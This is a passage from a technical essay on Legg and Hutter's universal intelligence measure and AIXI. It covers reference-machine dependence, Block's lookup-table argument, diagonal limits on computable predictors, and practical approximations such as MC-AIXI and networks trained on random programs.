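Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, attributes the ranking's dependence on the reference machine to the separation of software from the body that runs it. Let $f_1$ be an agent's software, $f_2$ the machine that interprets it, and $f_3$ the body and surroundings in which it succeeds or fails. Its performance is $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, so a different interpreter can change the result even if the software stays the same. A score for $f_1$ alone is therefore subjective. Bennett (2025), in _What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_, calls the mistake "computational dualism" because, in Bennett's view, AI researchers give a Turing machine the role that Descartes gave the pineal gland, which he thought connected mind and body.

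Bennett's alternative treats software, body and environment as one system and compares the tasks that systems complete. If system A completes all the tasks that system B does and some others, A is more adaptable. When several sets of rules fit an agent's experience, Bennett chooses the "weakest" set, the one that can be used to complete the most tasks, over the shortest. For example, a rule of chess that applies in every game is weaker than a record of one game. A program can calculate weakness if the vocabulary for describing tasks is finite. In Bennett's experiments, weakness was a substantially better guide than description length.

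This diagnosis fits AIXI better than it fits the score. Legg and Hutter define an agent by what it does after each history, so the definition already covers whatever hardware or body produces the behaviour. The reference machine only determines how much each environment counts and doesn't run the agent, so joining the agent to its body would leave those weights just as arbitrary. Bennett's comparison needs no weights when one system can do everything the other can. But a chess program and a translation program each complete tasks that the other can't. To rank them, we would have to count or weigh the tasks, and the count would depend on the vocabulary that describes them.

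### Choosing a machine by convention

Algorithmic information theorists usually handle the choice of machine by proving only results that hold for every universal machine, according to *Realism about the external world* (2026). By that standard, the universal intelligence score ranks no agent above another. If two agents ever behave differently, each has a buddy environment in which it gets more reward than the other. Choosing a machine that gives enough weight to one agent's buddy environment puts that agent ahead. Any claim that one agent is more intelligent than another therefore has to specify the machine.

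The score depends on a conventional choice of reference machine, much as a decathlon score depends on the points tables. Different tables could produce a different winner, whereas switching from metres to feet never changes which of two people is taller. The decathlon result still means something, because officials fix the tables before the event and don't design them around one athlete.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends a convention of this kind for prediction. Everyone would agree on one machine as a "Schelling point", an option people can settle on because they expect others to do the same. They would then use interpreters to run their preferred languages on it. If the agreed machine keeps the constants in the theorems small, the exact choice matters little. The choice matters more for agents, since one bit can reverse a close ranking and a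 dogma can last forever.

A score on an agreed machine is still useful if nobody designed the machine with the competing agents in mind, and a ranking would be more convincing if several simple machines produced it. Leike and Hutter built each of their bad machines around a particular policy, first action or lifetime, so their proofs don't show that ordinary programming languages would disagree as badly, though no theorem guarantees that they would agree. Someone has to choose the machine, and that choice can change which agent comes first, even though Legg and Hutter described their measure as free of subjective criteria.

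## Whether an agent that has met every environment is still an agent

Weights matter because an agent starts out not knowing which environment it is in. An agent that had already experienced every environment might seem to avoid this problem, because it wouldn't need to favor simple environments or any others. It would also be "general" in the most literal sense. Legg and Hutter don't discuss such an agent, but their definitions are enough to test the idea.

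### Why no agent could have met them all

There are infinitely many computable environments. The Two Coins Game alone has infinitely many versions, since the coins could be fair until round 10 and loaded afterwards, or fair until round 11, and so on. These games also never end, so an agent that waited for one to finish before starting the next would never reach the second.

The agent could instead alternate between environments. It could play one step of the first, then one step each of the first two, then one step each of the first three, and so on, resuming each where it left off. It would eventually reach every step of every environment, but it would never finish. After a million steps, it would have entered about 1,400 environments and played at most about 1,400 steps in any one.

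An agent can't experience everything that could happen in even one environment in a single lifetime. What happens depends on its actions, and with two actions to choose from at each step, there are over a million ways to act in the first 20 steps. An agent that has gone through one of the two doors can't go back and try the other. For it to see every outcome, someone would have to restart the environment repeatedly without erasing the agent's memory.

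### What complete experience would leave open

Suppose an agent did have a complete memory of every computable environment, and we put it in one of them without telling it which. It will always find infinitely many environments in its memory that match what it has seen so far. Because a program can store and replay any finite history, some computable environment produces the agent's exact history followed by any given *percept* (an observation together with its reward). The agent therefore can't use its memory alone to rule out any next percept.

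*Universal Intelligence* describes an ordinary agent's position in similar terms. Many hypotheses usually fit the agent's observations, so it needs something besides those observations to choose among them. The agent with complete experience merely starts with a full list of hypotheses, as AIXI does, and still lacks a set of weights for them.

Its past could supply the weights if it had lived in some environments more often than in others. Imagine two veterans of the coin game who have each played it in 1,000 earlier lives. In some of those lives the coins stayed fair forever. In the rest, each coin began to land heads nine times in ten after round 1,000. Both veterans now start a new game, and the coins look fair for the first 1,000 rounds. If each veteran judges by how often each version came up before, their chances of winning the next round look like this:

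| Earlier lives | Guess 1 | Guess 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 always fair, 100 loaded later | 0.468 | 0.306 |
| 100 always fair, 900 loaded later | 0.212 | 0.754 |

The first veteran guesses 1 and the second guesses 2. They have met the same environments and disagree only because they met them in different proportions. Their experience therefore works as a prior, and we have replaced an arbitrary choice of reference machine with an arbitrary choice of past. If a veteran had spent infinitely many lives in each version, even the proportions would depend on the order in which we counted the lives.

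The veterans also still learn. If the next two rounds both come up two heads, the first veteran should conclude that the coins have probably changed and start guessing 2. It already knew about both versions of the game, but it had to find out which one it was playing.

We could try to spare the agent this work by giving it a perfect specialist for each environment. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, call such a specialist a *pre-established agent*, meaning the agent from some fixed family that scores highest in a given environment. The name comes from the philosopher Leibniz, who held that God had programmed mind and body in advance to act in harmony without having to interact. A pre-established agent likewise fits its environment from the start and doesn't need to adapt, but it will usually fail badly in a different one.

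Zimmermann and colleagues define an agent's loss in an environment as the gap between its score and the specialist's. They then look for the agent whose largest loss is smallest, and call it a Gödel agent. In the coin game, suppose an agent that keeps a tally averages 0.49 per round with fair coins and 0.80 with loaded ones:

| Agent | Fair coins | Loaded coins | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
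| Always guesses 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Keeps a tally | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The tally-keeper, which has no specialty, is the Gödel agent of this small family. A library containing both specialists would do no better than either one until something chose between them, and that choice requires a tally or something like it.

The universal intelligence score has no separate place for experience. It starts every agent afresh in each environment, with an empty history. Legg and Hutter point out that a practical test that ran through environments from the shortest program to the longest would have to reset the agent each time, or the agent could cheat by learning the order. Anything an agent remembers from earlier lives must therefore be part of its rule $\pi$. If $h_0$ is the record of those lives, the veteran's rule is

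$$\pi'(h) = \pi(h_0 h),$$

which means that it responds to a new history $h$ as the original agent would respond to $h_0$ followed by $h$. A newly built agent with the rule $\pi'$ gets the same score as the veteran.

### Block's machine

An agent that has met every environment could store the action it would choose after every possible history, then look up each move instead of weighing environments. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a machine of this kind to argue that behaviour alone can't make something intelligent.

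Block was arguing against a view inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On this view, a machine has conversational intelligence if it can respond sensibly to anything anyone might type. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party always responds sensibly. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine narrows the list to conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, and so on.

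The machine can respond sensibly to anything, so it counts as intelligent on this view. According to Block, it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it in. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and may look like a genius, though he is only copying each one's moves against the other.

The list would be impossibly long. Block estimates that it would contain about $10^{1500}$ conversations, based on the estimated number of 20-word English sentences. His more compact version, which stores just one reply to each thing the judge might say, would still need about $10^{750}$ replies if the judge types half of the 100 sentences in a conversation. Block answers that size doesn't matter because the view he attacks is about what intelligence is, so a machine that is merely conceivable is enough to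 refute it.

Another objection is that sensible behaviour may count as intelligent only if the machine produces it without an exponential explosion of search. This draws on the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert such an explosion. Block replies that the objection concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the machine.

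Block extends the argument from conversation to behaviour in general. An intelligent creature could have eyes that send its brain pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many sequences of such pictures fit into a given time, so programmers could in principle store a response to each in a table. Legg and Hutter's agents have finitely many actions and percepts by definition, so a table can imitate any of them for a limited time.

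### A table that nearly matches AIXI

Leike and Hutter prove that such a table can come as close as we like to the highest possible universal intelligence score. Their proof uses the later version of the score, with discounting. Let $\pi_k$ be an agent that copies AIXI's action after every possible history for the first $k$ steps and then takes one fixed action forever, say "left".

In any environment, the two agents behave identically for $k$ steps, so they expect the same rewards up to that point. They can differ only in later rewards. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and if the agents discount by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, the later rewards make up this share of the total weight:

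$$\frac{\gamma^{k+1} + \gamma^{k+2} + \cdots}{\gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots} = \gamma^k.$$

The agents' values therefore differ by at most $\gamma^k$ in every environment. The score is a weighted sum of these values, and the weights $w_\nu$ add up to at most 1, so

$$\Upsilon(\text{AIXI}) - \Upsilon(\pi_k) = \sum_\nu w_\nu \left(V_\nu^{\text{AIXI}} - V_\nu^{\pi_k}\right) \le \gamma^k.$$

As $k$ grows, $\gamma^k$ shrinks to zero, so a long enough table comes within any margin we choose.

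The result also holds for the 2007 formula, which has no discounting. Total reward in each environment is at most 1, so the reward AIXI can still expect after step $k$ shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. The rate varies by environment, and no simple formula gives the length of the table.

With discounting, we can calculate the table's size. For a discount of 0.95 and a margin of 0.01, we need $0.95^k < 0.01$, and the smallest such $k$ is 90. If there are ten possible percepts, the table has one entry for the first action, ten for the second, a hundred for the third, and so on up to $10^{89}$ for the ninetieth, or about $1.1 \times 10^{89}$ in total. The agent's own past actions don't add any entries, because the table already determines them.

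Hibbard cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the physical universe contains no more than $10^{90}$ bits. With two possible actions, each entry takes one bit, so the table would need about a ninth of that capacity, and adding one more step would exceed it.

The size depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks:

| Discount per step | Steps needed for a margin of 0.01 | Entries with ten percepts |
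|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | about 1.1 million |
| 0.9 | 44 | about $10^{43}$ |
| 0.95 | 90 | about $10^{89}$ |
| 0.99 | 459 | about $10^{458}$ |

A phone could store the first of these tables. (The proof shows only that these lengths are sufficient. A shorter table might do, since the copy can still collect some reward after its entries run out.)

Filling in the table is a separate problem. Any finite table can be written into a program, so a program with the right entries, AIXI's actions, exists. But AIXI is not computable, so no single program can work out those entries for tables of every length.

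From step 91 on, the table agent goes left whatever happens. If only "right" is rewarded from then on, the agent gets no more reward, so it is far from asymptotically optimal. This barely affects its score because the steps after the ninetieth together carry less than 1% of the weight.

### Does the table learn or decide anything?

A smaller table makes the question easier to think about. Suppose an agent plays three rounds of the Two Coins Game. It guesses 2 if more than two thirds of the coins so far have landed heads, 0 if fewer than one third have, and 1 otherwise. We could build it with a counter. We could also write out its guess for every case, which takes one entry for the first round, three for the second and nine for the third:

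| Heads in round 1 | Heads in round 2 | Guess in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

These are four of the thirteen entries. The counter and the table both change their guess in response to what they see, and nobody could tell them apart just by watching them play. But to play a thousand rounds, the counter needs only two running totals, while the table would need more than $10^{476}$ entries.

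By Legg and Hutter's definition, both versions are the same agent in the three-round game, because they make the same guess after every history. In this mathematical sense, every deterministic agent is a table, and AIXI is an infinite one. So an agent that has stored all its responses is still an agent under this definition.

Legg and Hutter accept this. In reply to Block, they write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of precomputed answers. An agent with a very high score can solve a huge range of problems, and that is what they wanted to measure. They reject efficiency as part of the definition for a similar reason. A rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

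This reply fits the formula better than it fits the informal definition behind it. Legg and Hutter took from psychologists the idea that intelligence is not "the ability to deal with a fully known environment". They also write that handling a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence, and that intelligence is learning as quickly as the problem allows. The formula partly reflects this, because no agent can score well unless it responds to what it observes. But an agent gets the same score whether it works out its responses at the time or someone stored them beforehand.

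Block is also addressing a partly different question from Legg and Hutter. He says that by "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, not being more intelligent than someone else. Legg and Hutter wanted a scale for comparing agents, and a table could rank near the top of that scale without having any thoughts. The two positions conflict only if a high score is supposed to show that an agent thinks, and Legg and Hutter say that understanding matters to them only if it affects performance.

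The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes Block's verdict on the table itself. McDermott traces the lookup-table argument to a remark by John McCarthy in 1956 and says that almost everyone who hears it accepts it. Block's case looks easy because his programmers obviously did the thinking when they wrote the replies, but a table can also be made without writing them by hand. If cognitive science one day produces a program that models a human mind, a mechanical procedure could turn it into a table that gives the same replies for an hour, much as we turned the counter into thirteen entries. McDermott sees this table as an "optimized" version of the program, with the same intelligence but a shorter lifespan, and argues that anyone who grants the program mental states should grant them to the table too.

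McDermott's argument works best against the claim that a table is obviously unintelligent. It is weaker as evidence that the table is intelligent, because the procedure had to run the model on every possible conversation, and one can say that all the thinking took place then. One can't say this of the AIXI table, since no program could have carried out the calculations in general. A table whose correct entries came about by pure chance would score just as well. Block similarly notes that his machine's strings could logically come into existence without any programmers.

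*Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, agrees that his machine isn't intelligent but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner workings. A judge would have trouble finding the flaw in one conversation, because Block's programmers can prepare for anything the judge types, but several judges together might find it. McDermott observes that the judges must not compare notes if the machine is to go undetected, because the same table governs all the conversations and comparing them might reveal it.

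We can extend Block's argument about intelligence to agency. Deciding involves comparing options, and the table compares none. It goes left because the entry is "left", and the merits of going right play no part at that moment. On this view, the decision belongs to whoever or whatever filled in the entry. The counter is a hard case because it follows a fixed rule and doesn't compare options either. If an agent must compare options, the counter isn't one, even though it adapts to the coins. A requirement that excludes the table but not the counter would have to concern how the agent uses its experience.

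### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition with such a requirement. He described a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks went beyond that experience. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning test based on this definition, explains that developers can "buy" any level of skill for a system by giving it unlimited built-in knowledge or training data. The system's skill is then a poor measure of its ability to generalise.

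The AIXI table is an extreme case of built-in skill. All of its success comes from entries that were there at the start, and it acquires no new skill as it runs. It would presumably rate very low under Chollet's definition, although its universal intelligence score is within 0.01 of the maximum.

The two definitions can also conflict for ordinary agents. Suppose the coins are loaded, and one player always guesses 2 because its designer knew about the coins. A second player starts without knowing this and works it out in 20 rounds. The first player earns more, so it has the higher value in this environment. Only the second player has shown any intelligence by Chollet's definition.

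Legg and Hutter's score rewards fast learning, because a slow learner loses reward while it learns. *Universal Intelligence* notes that a high-scoring agent could be called "data efficient" for this reason. The score also penalizes knowledge that fits only one environment, since a player that always guesses 2 does badly with fair coins. But it doesn't penalize knowledge itself, so a designer who can build a bigger table can always raise the score towards the maximum.

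The psychologist Raymond Cattell drew a related distinction between *fluid* intelligence, a general ability to deal with new problems, and *crystallised* intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired. Legg and Hutter raise a similar contrast when they ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn faster, while the adult makes fewer mistakes. They trace disagreement over the answer to how much time an agent should get to learn a task. Chollet's definition favours the child. A table has only what the adult has learned, without the ability the adult used to learn it.

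*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue about Chollet's proposal to define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. One speaker likes the definition very much. The other doubts that such a broad everyday notion can be reduced to it, and accepts only that acquiring skills efficiently is one way of showing intelligence.

It is also unclear how to count what a system knew at the start. The table has $10^{89}$ entries when written out as a list, but a shorter program might produce the same list. AIXI starts with a prior that covers every computable environment, yet a few lines of mathematics define it. Chollet's formal definition uses algorithmic information theory, so it measures built-in knowledge by program length. But program length depends on the reference machine, and the choice of machine is arbitrary here too.

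The forum post *General intelligence test* suggests a simpler criterion, that a general intelligence doesn't act stupidly in a novel environment. The tester should therefore pick something the agent wasn't prepared for and not announce it in advance. One commenter separates knowledge from adaptability and remarks that a giant lookup table written in stone could hold all the knowledge needed to pass the Turing test without being adaptable; any adaptability that went into the table was its designer's.

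No tester could apply this criterion to an agent that had met every environment, because no environment would be new to it. A tester could apply it to the AIXI table by waiting until step 91.

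## Why every computable agent fails somewhere

The AIXI table fails after step 90 because its entries run out. An agent that computes each action as it goes doesn't have this limit, but it still fails in some environment. If a program can compute the agent's actions, an environment's program can compute them too and give low reward for whichever action the agent chooses.

### An environment that runs the agent

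In each round of a guessing game, the agent names a bit, 0 or 1, and the environment then reveals its own bit. If the two match in round $k$, the agent gets a reward of $2^{-k}$, so perfect play earns a total reward of 1.

For any computable agent $\pi$ that doesn't act at random, we can write an environment that contains a copy of $\pi$'s program. Before each round, the environment runs the copy on the history $\pi$ would have by then, and sets the bit it will reveal to the opposite of the copy's guess. The agent $\pi$ is therefore wrong in every round and earns nothing. The revealed bits form the same sequence whichever agent is playing, so another agent that happened to output that sequence would be right every time and earn 1. This is a *diagonal argument*, a kind of proof that goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor.

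For example, suppose the agent names whichever bit has come up more often so far, and 0 if there is a tie. It starts with 0, so the environment reveals 1. Now 1 is ahead, so the agent names 1 and the environment reveals 0. The count is tied again, and the pattern repeats. We could repair this agent with an extra rule: once there are at least two bits, if they have alternated perfectly, expect them to keep alternating. The repaired agent is a different program, and it fails on a different sequence:

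| Agent | Sequence on which it is always wrong |
|---|---|
| Names the more frequent bit, or 0 in a tie | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 … |
| Continues a perfect alternation, otherwise as above | 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 … |

Noticing that it keeps losing doesn't help the agent. It might have a rule to switch its answer after a hundred wrong guesses in a row, but that rule is part of its program, so the copy switches in the same round.

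Acting at random helps up to a point. The environment can't predict a coin toss, but it can calculate the probability that the agent gives each bit and reveal the less likely one. An agent that names 1 with probability 0.9 is right one time in ten. An agent does best by giving both bits even odds, which makes it right half the time. Another agent could run the same calculation as the environment and always be right. Legg (2006) notes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that the environment may only be able to estimate these probabilities, so an agent whose odds are almost even could do very slightly better than half.

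### The guaranteed loss

The environment's program consists of the agent's own program plus some fixed instructions for running it and flipping the answer. If those instructions take $c$ bits, the environment $\delta_\pi$ satisfies

$$K(\delta_\pi) \le K(\pi) + c, \qquad\text{so its weight is}\qquad 2^{-K(\delta_\pi)} \ge 2^{-K(\pi)-c}.$$

In the universal intelligence score, $\pi$ earns none of this weight, while an agent that chooses its actions by coin toss earns about half of it. The constant $c$ depends on the reference machine but is the same for every agent. If $c$ is 100 bits, a 100-bit agent loses at least $2^{-200}$, or about $10^{-60}$, and a 1,000-bit agent loses at least $2^{-1100}$, or about $10^{-331}$.

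Simpler agents therefore have a larger guaranteed loss. A longer program only lowers this minimum, and it can still perform badly. The loss is relative to the best possible result in this one environment, so it doesn't measure how far $\pi$ scores below AIXI, which might guess badly there too. Even the lookup table that comes within 0.01 of AIXI's score is a program, so it also fails in some environment of this kind.

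### What Putnam and Gold's standards rule out

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of inductive reasoning. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents the argument as a conflict between two requirements for a universal prediction method: it should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable so that people can use it. No method can meet both. Putnam's proof, which drew on Gödel's, was more involved, but it is enough to construct a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one the method predicts.

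The result rules out a single computable predictor that learns every computable sequence. Each computable sequence still has a computable predictor, because the program that generates the sequence can also predict it. A predictor can also learn sequences more complex than itself. In an example similar to one of Legg's, a sequence starts with a billion coin tosses and continues with endless zeros. A program that always predicts 0 makes no errors after the tosses, even though the sequence almost certainly has no short program. The result doesn't apply to incomputable predictors. A weighted mixture of all computable hypotheses learns every computable sequence, but no environment can contain a working copy of it.

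The standard of success here is lenient because a predictor may make any finite number of mistakes, and nobody has to know when it has made the last one. Legg traces this standard to E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on identifying languages "in the limit". In Gold's setting, a learner has to settle on one correct description of what it observes, which for a sequence is a program that generates it. Such a learner doesn't predict the next bit, so there is no prediction to flip, but we can adapt the argument.

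No computable learner can eventually settle on a correct program for every computable sequence, just as none can predict them all. Suppose one could. Whatever bits it has seen so far, we could continue with zeros forever, or with a single 1 and then zeros forever. No program generates both sequences, so the learner must eventually change its answer on at least one of them. We try longer and longer stretches of both until it does, keep the bits that led to the change, and repeat from there. This procedure generates a computable sequence on which the learner keeps changing its answer forever, which contradicts the assumption.

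Solomonoff's predictor comes close to meeting both of Putnam's requirements, because a program can approximate its predictions to any accuracy if it runs long enough. But no program can compute how accurate the approximation is so far, and a forecaster has to stop and give an answer. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which must fail on some computable sequence. If no computable rule decides, nobody can carry out the method.

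*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two defences of Solomonoff's method can't be used together. The first is that the choice of reference machine matters little because the predictions converge in the long run. The second is that incomputability matters little because computable approximations exist. The defences conflict because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the original.

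### Powerful predictors must be long

Even if no program can learn every computable sequence, one might still learn all the simple ones. Legg worked out how long a program must be to learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

For any $n$, some predictor can learn every infinite sequence generated by a program of at most $n$ bits. Some programs of this length produce output forever, while others stop or get stuck. Let $h$ be the number that produce output forever, and suppose the predictor has this number built in. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of at most $n$ bits side by side until $h$ of them have produced enough output to include that bit. It then follows one whose output matches the sequence so far. Without $h$, it couldn't determine when to stop waiting for the rest. Eventually only the $h$ endless programs produce enough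 output, and after enough observations the predictor makes no more mistakes.

Writing down $h$ takes slightly more than $n$ bits. For $n = 1{,}000$ it takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed length. Much shorter predictors are impossible because of the diagonal argument. If a predictor $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, then the sequence $\omega_p$ on which it always fails must be more complex than that. But the complexity of $\omega_p$ is at most $K(p) + c$, so

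$$n < K(\omega_p) \le K(p) + c, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad K(p) > n - c.$$

A single sequence can make all short predictors fail. To construct such a sequence, Legg describes a program that counts the errors of every predictor shorter than $n$ bits and always copies the one with the fewest. Each bit of the program's diagonal sequence is the opposite of what the program predicts, so whichever predictor it copies makes another error. All the short predictors therefore keep making errors forever.

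Beyond some level of complexity, nobody could even prove that such a powerful predictor works. Suppose a program searches through all proofs in some consistent formal system for one showing that a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits, and then prints that predictor. The program is short, because it only has to contain the rules of the system and the number one million. But any such predictor must have a complexity of about a million bits, so a short program can't print it. The search therefore never succeeds, which means that no such proof exists. Legg estimates that for reasonable systems and machines this barrier appears at a complexity of around 1,000 bits.

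A shorter predictor is enough if the sequences don't take too long to compute. Legg describes a single fixed program that learns every sequence, however complex, whose $k$-th bit some program can produce in fewer than $2^k$ steps once $k$ is large enough. After $k$ bits, it runs all programs of at most $k$ bits for $2^{k+1}$ steps each and predicts the next bit using the first one whose output matches the bits so far. This can take about $5 \times 10^{30}$ steps after only 50 bits. The program fails on its own diagonal sequence, but generating that sequence requires running the predictor, which takes longer than the limit allows. A higher limit, such as $2^{2^k}$, would also work. Sequences that require long predictors therefore take extremely long to compute.

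The lower bound holds even when computing time is taken into account. Flipping a bit takes little computation, so the diagonal sequence takes barely more time or memory to generate than the predictor takes to run. Legg adds that the results carry over to agents, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring reward.

### How incomputable AIXI is

AIXI has no diagonal environment, because no program can compute AIXI's actions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that AIXI is incomputable with their own diagonal argument. If AIXI were computable, a computable environment could give a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first does something else. AIXI would never get a reward there, and it would learn to expect almost none.

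But the environment has some starting weight, say $2^{-300}$. It also predicts every reward correctly, so its weight never falls below $2^{-300}$. By AIXI's own calculation, doing something else would therefore always be worth at least $2^{-300}$. Once AIXI expected less than that from carrying on, it would have to do something else, which contradicts the assumption that it never does. (An agent that explored at random would escape from this environment with one lucky action. The guessing game has no such way out.)

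AIXI is incomputable, but it still fails in some environments. Kim and Lee cite a sharper form of Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility result: for any margin below 1/4, every deterministic agent has some environment where it keeps falling short of the best available value by more than that margin.

Some incomputable things are harder to approximate than others. A function is *limit computable* if some program gives a series of answers that eventually settles on the right one, even though nobody can tell when it has settled. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* described AIXI as limit computable. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI is not limit computable with an infinite horizon and the original definition of value, at least on some reference machines.

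A device that could tell whether any given program will ever stop would let an ordinary program compute anything limit computable. A second, stronger device could answer the same question about programs that use the first, and a third about programs that use the second. In the worst case allowed by Leike and Hutter's bounds, computing the original AIXI would require the third device.

Ties between actions are one cause of the difficulty. If two actions have exactly the same expected reward, an agent can never establish that they are equal by computing better and better approximations. It can avoid this problem by accepting any action whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best.

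Another cause is that the original definition counts only rewards in futures that go on forever, although some environments can end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and the environment then ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the original definition, the second action is better. Leike and Hutter correct this by counting all rewards, which also makes the best action easier to compute. With both changes, they obtain a limit-computable agent that stays within any chosen margin of the highest expected reward, and the margin can shrink over time.

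*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours a variant called reflective AIXI, which relies on the kind of reflective oracle that Kim and Lee used. A limit-computable version of the oracle exists, so a program can approximate this agent and supply a provisional action at any time. But if a computable rule decides when to take the provisional action, the result is again a computable agent, so it too has a diagonal environment.

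### AIXItl and its cost

Hutter's computable version of AIXI, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs that are at most $l$ bits long and run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. These programs are candidate agents, not models of the environment. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, each one outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward it will earn. AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest estimate.

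A bad program could be selected because it outputs a very high estimate of its expected reward. AIXI*tl* therefore uses only programs with a proof, of limited length, that their estimates never exceed their actual expected reward in the universal mixture. It finds these proofs before its first action by checking every string of the permitted length. If proofs can be 1,000 bits long, it must check about $10^{301}$ strings.

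Each later cycle takes on the order of $2^l \times t$ steps. If programs can be up to 100 bits long and each runs for a million steps, the agent needs about $10^{36}$ steps per action. A computer that performed $10^{18}$ steps per second would take about 40 billion years to choose a single action.

AIXI*tl* does at least as well as every program within its limits, judged by each program's provable estimate of its own reward. It can miss a program that acts well but can't estimate its reward, or one with no short proof that its estimate isn't too high. Hutter expected AIXI*tl* to approach AIXI "in some sense" as the limits grow. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that convergence can be proved under certain conditions on how the agent values its future, depending on the strength of the proof system.

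AIXI*tl* is also very short for such a powerful program, because its length grows only with the logarithm of its limits $t$ and $l$. The diagonal argument therefore gives a fairly simple environment in which it always fails. For large enough $l$, the program for that environment is much shorter than $l$ bits. AIXI*tl* still fails there because the environment runs a copy of AIXI*tl* in every cycle, which takes far longer than the $t$ steps allowed to each candidate.

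### An approximation that ran on a workstation

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presented the first practical version of AIXI. This version samples possible futures instead of examining all of them, and concentrates on the promising ones. It also replaces the mixture of all programs with a mixture of *context trees*, which predict the next bit from a limited number of the most recent bits. As in AIXI, simpler models start with more weight.

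The agent started without knowing the rules of any of its test problems, which included small mazes, noughts and crosses, and a three-card version of poker. It did at least as well as two other learning agents on every small problem where the comparison was possible. It came close to the best possible results after between 2,500 cycles of experience for a maze and 5 million for poker, with between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds of search per action.

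In one problem, the agent had to sit while listening for a tiger behind one of two doors, then stand up and open the other door. It averaged a reward of 3.97 per cycle. When Veness and colleagues replaced its search with one that didn't plan several steps ahead, the average fell to −0.97.

The hardest test was a version of the video game Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states, in which the agent could sense only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

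The context trees reached back at most 96 bits, and each cycle of Pac-Man took 26 bits to record, so the agent's model covered fewer than four cycles. A very short program could describe a game that rewarded recalling a random signal from ten cycles earlier, but these trees couldn't represent the connection. Veness and colleagues also thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. Because the agent could plan only a few steps ahead, they had to add random exploration, which AIXI doesn't use.

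### Networks trained on random programs

A neural network can also learn to imitate Solomonoff's predictor from examples. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs in a universal programming language with seven instructions. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps and trained networks to predict its output, one symbol at a time. With unlimited data and a network able to represent the optimal predictor, the network's predictions would approach Solomonoff's as the limits on the programs grew.

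Most random programs do nothing interesting. The researchers made interesting programs 137 times as common by favouring some instructions over others. They proved that the resulting predictor stays universal under this kind of change, as long as every program still has some chance of appearing.

They tested five types of network on three kinds of data:

| Data | Main results |
|---|---|
| Sequences whose next bit depends on a varying number of recent bits | The largest Transformer matched the best possible predictor, and the largest LSTM came close |
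| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings | The largest Transformer did best by a clear margin |
| Outputs of random programs | Larger networks did better, and longer programs were harder to predict |

A Transformer is the type of network behind today's language models, and an LSTM is an older type that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. All the networks beat the researchers' benchmark on the random programs, but the benchmark was loose. The researchers had calculated it from the programs themselves, which the networks never saw.

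The networks had trained on sequences of 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024, the Transformers performed badly, while the LSTMs did best. A predictor that had learned the underlying programs would have kept running them. Transformers trained only on random programs did slightly better than before on the algorithmic tasks, so some of what they had learned carried over. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that any of the networks is universal, and by the diagonal argument none of them is.

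They also suggest that language models may roughly approximate Solomonoff's method, and that human text is better training data for human tasks than the output of random programs. Later work, including Young and Witbrock's *Transformers as Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2025), pursues the same comparison. Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison explains much, because for any computable predictor we can choose a reference machine and limits that make it count as an approximation. It is more informative to ask which patterns a network favours and where they occur. The experiments with random programs provide some evidence of that kind, since they show which networks can learn which patterns, and at what lengths.

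### What a bounded agent can have

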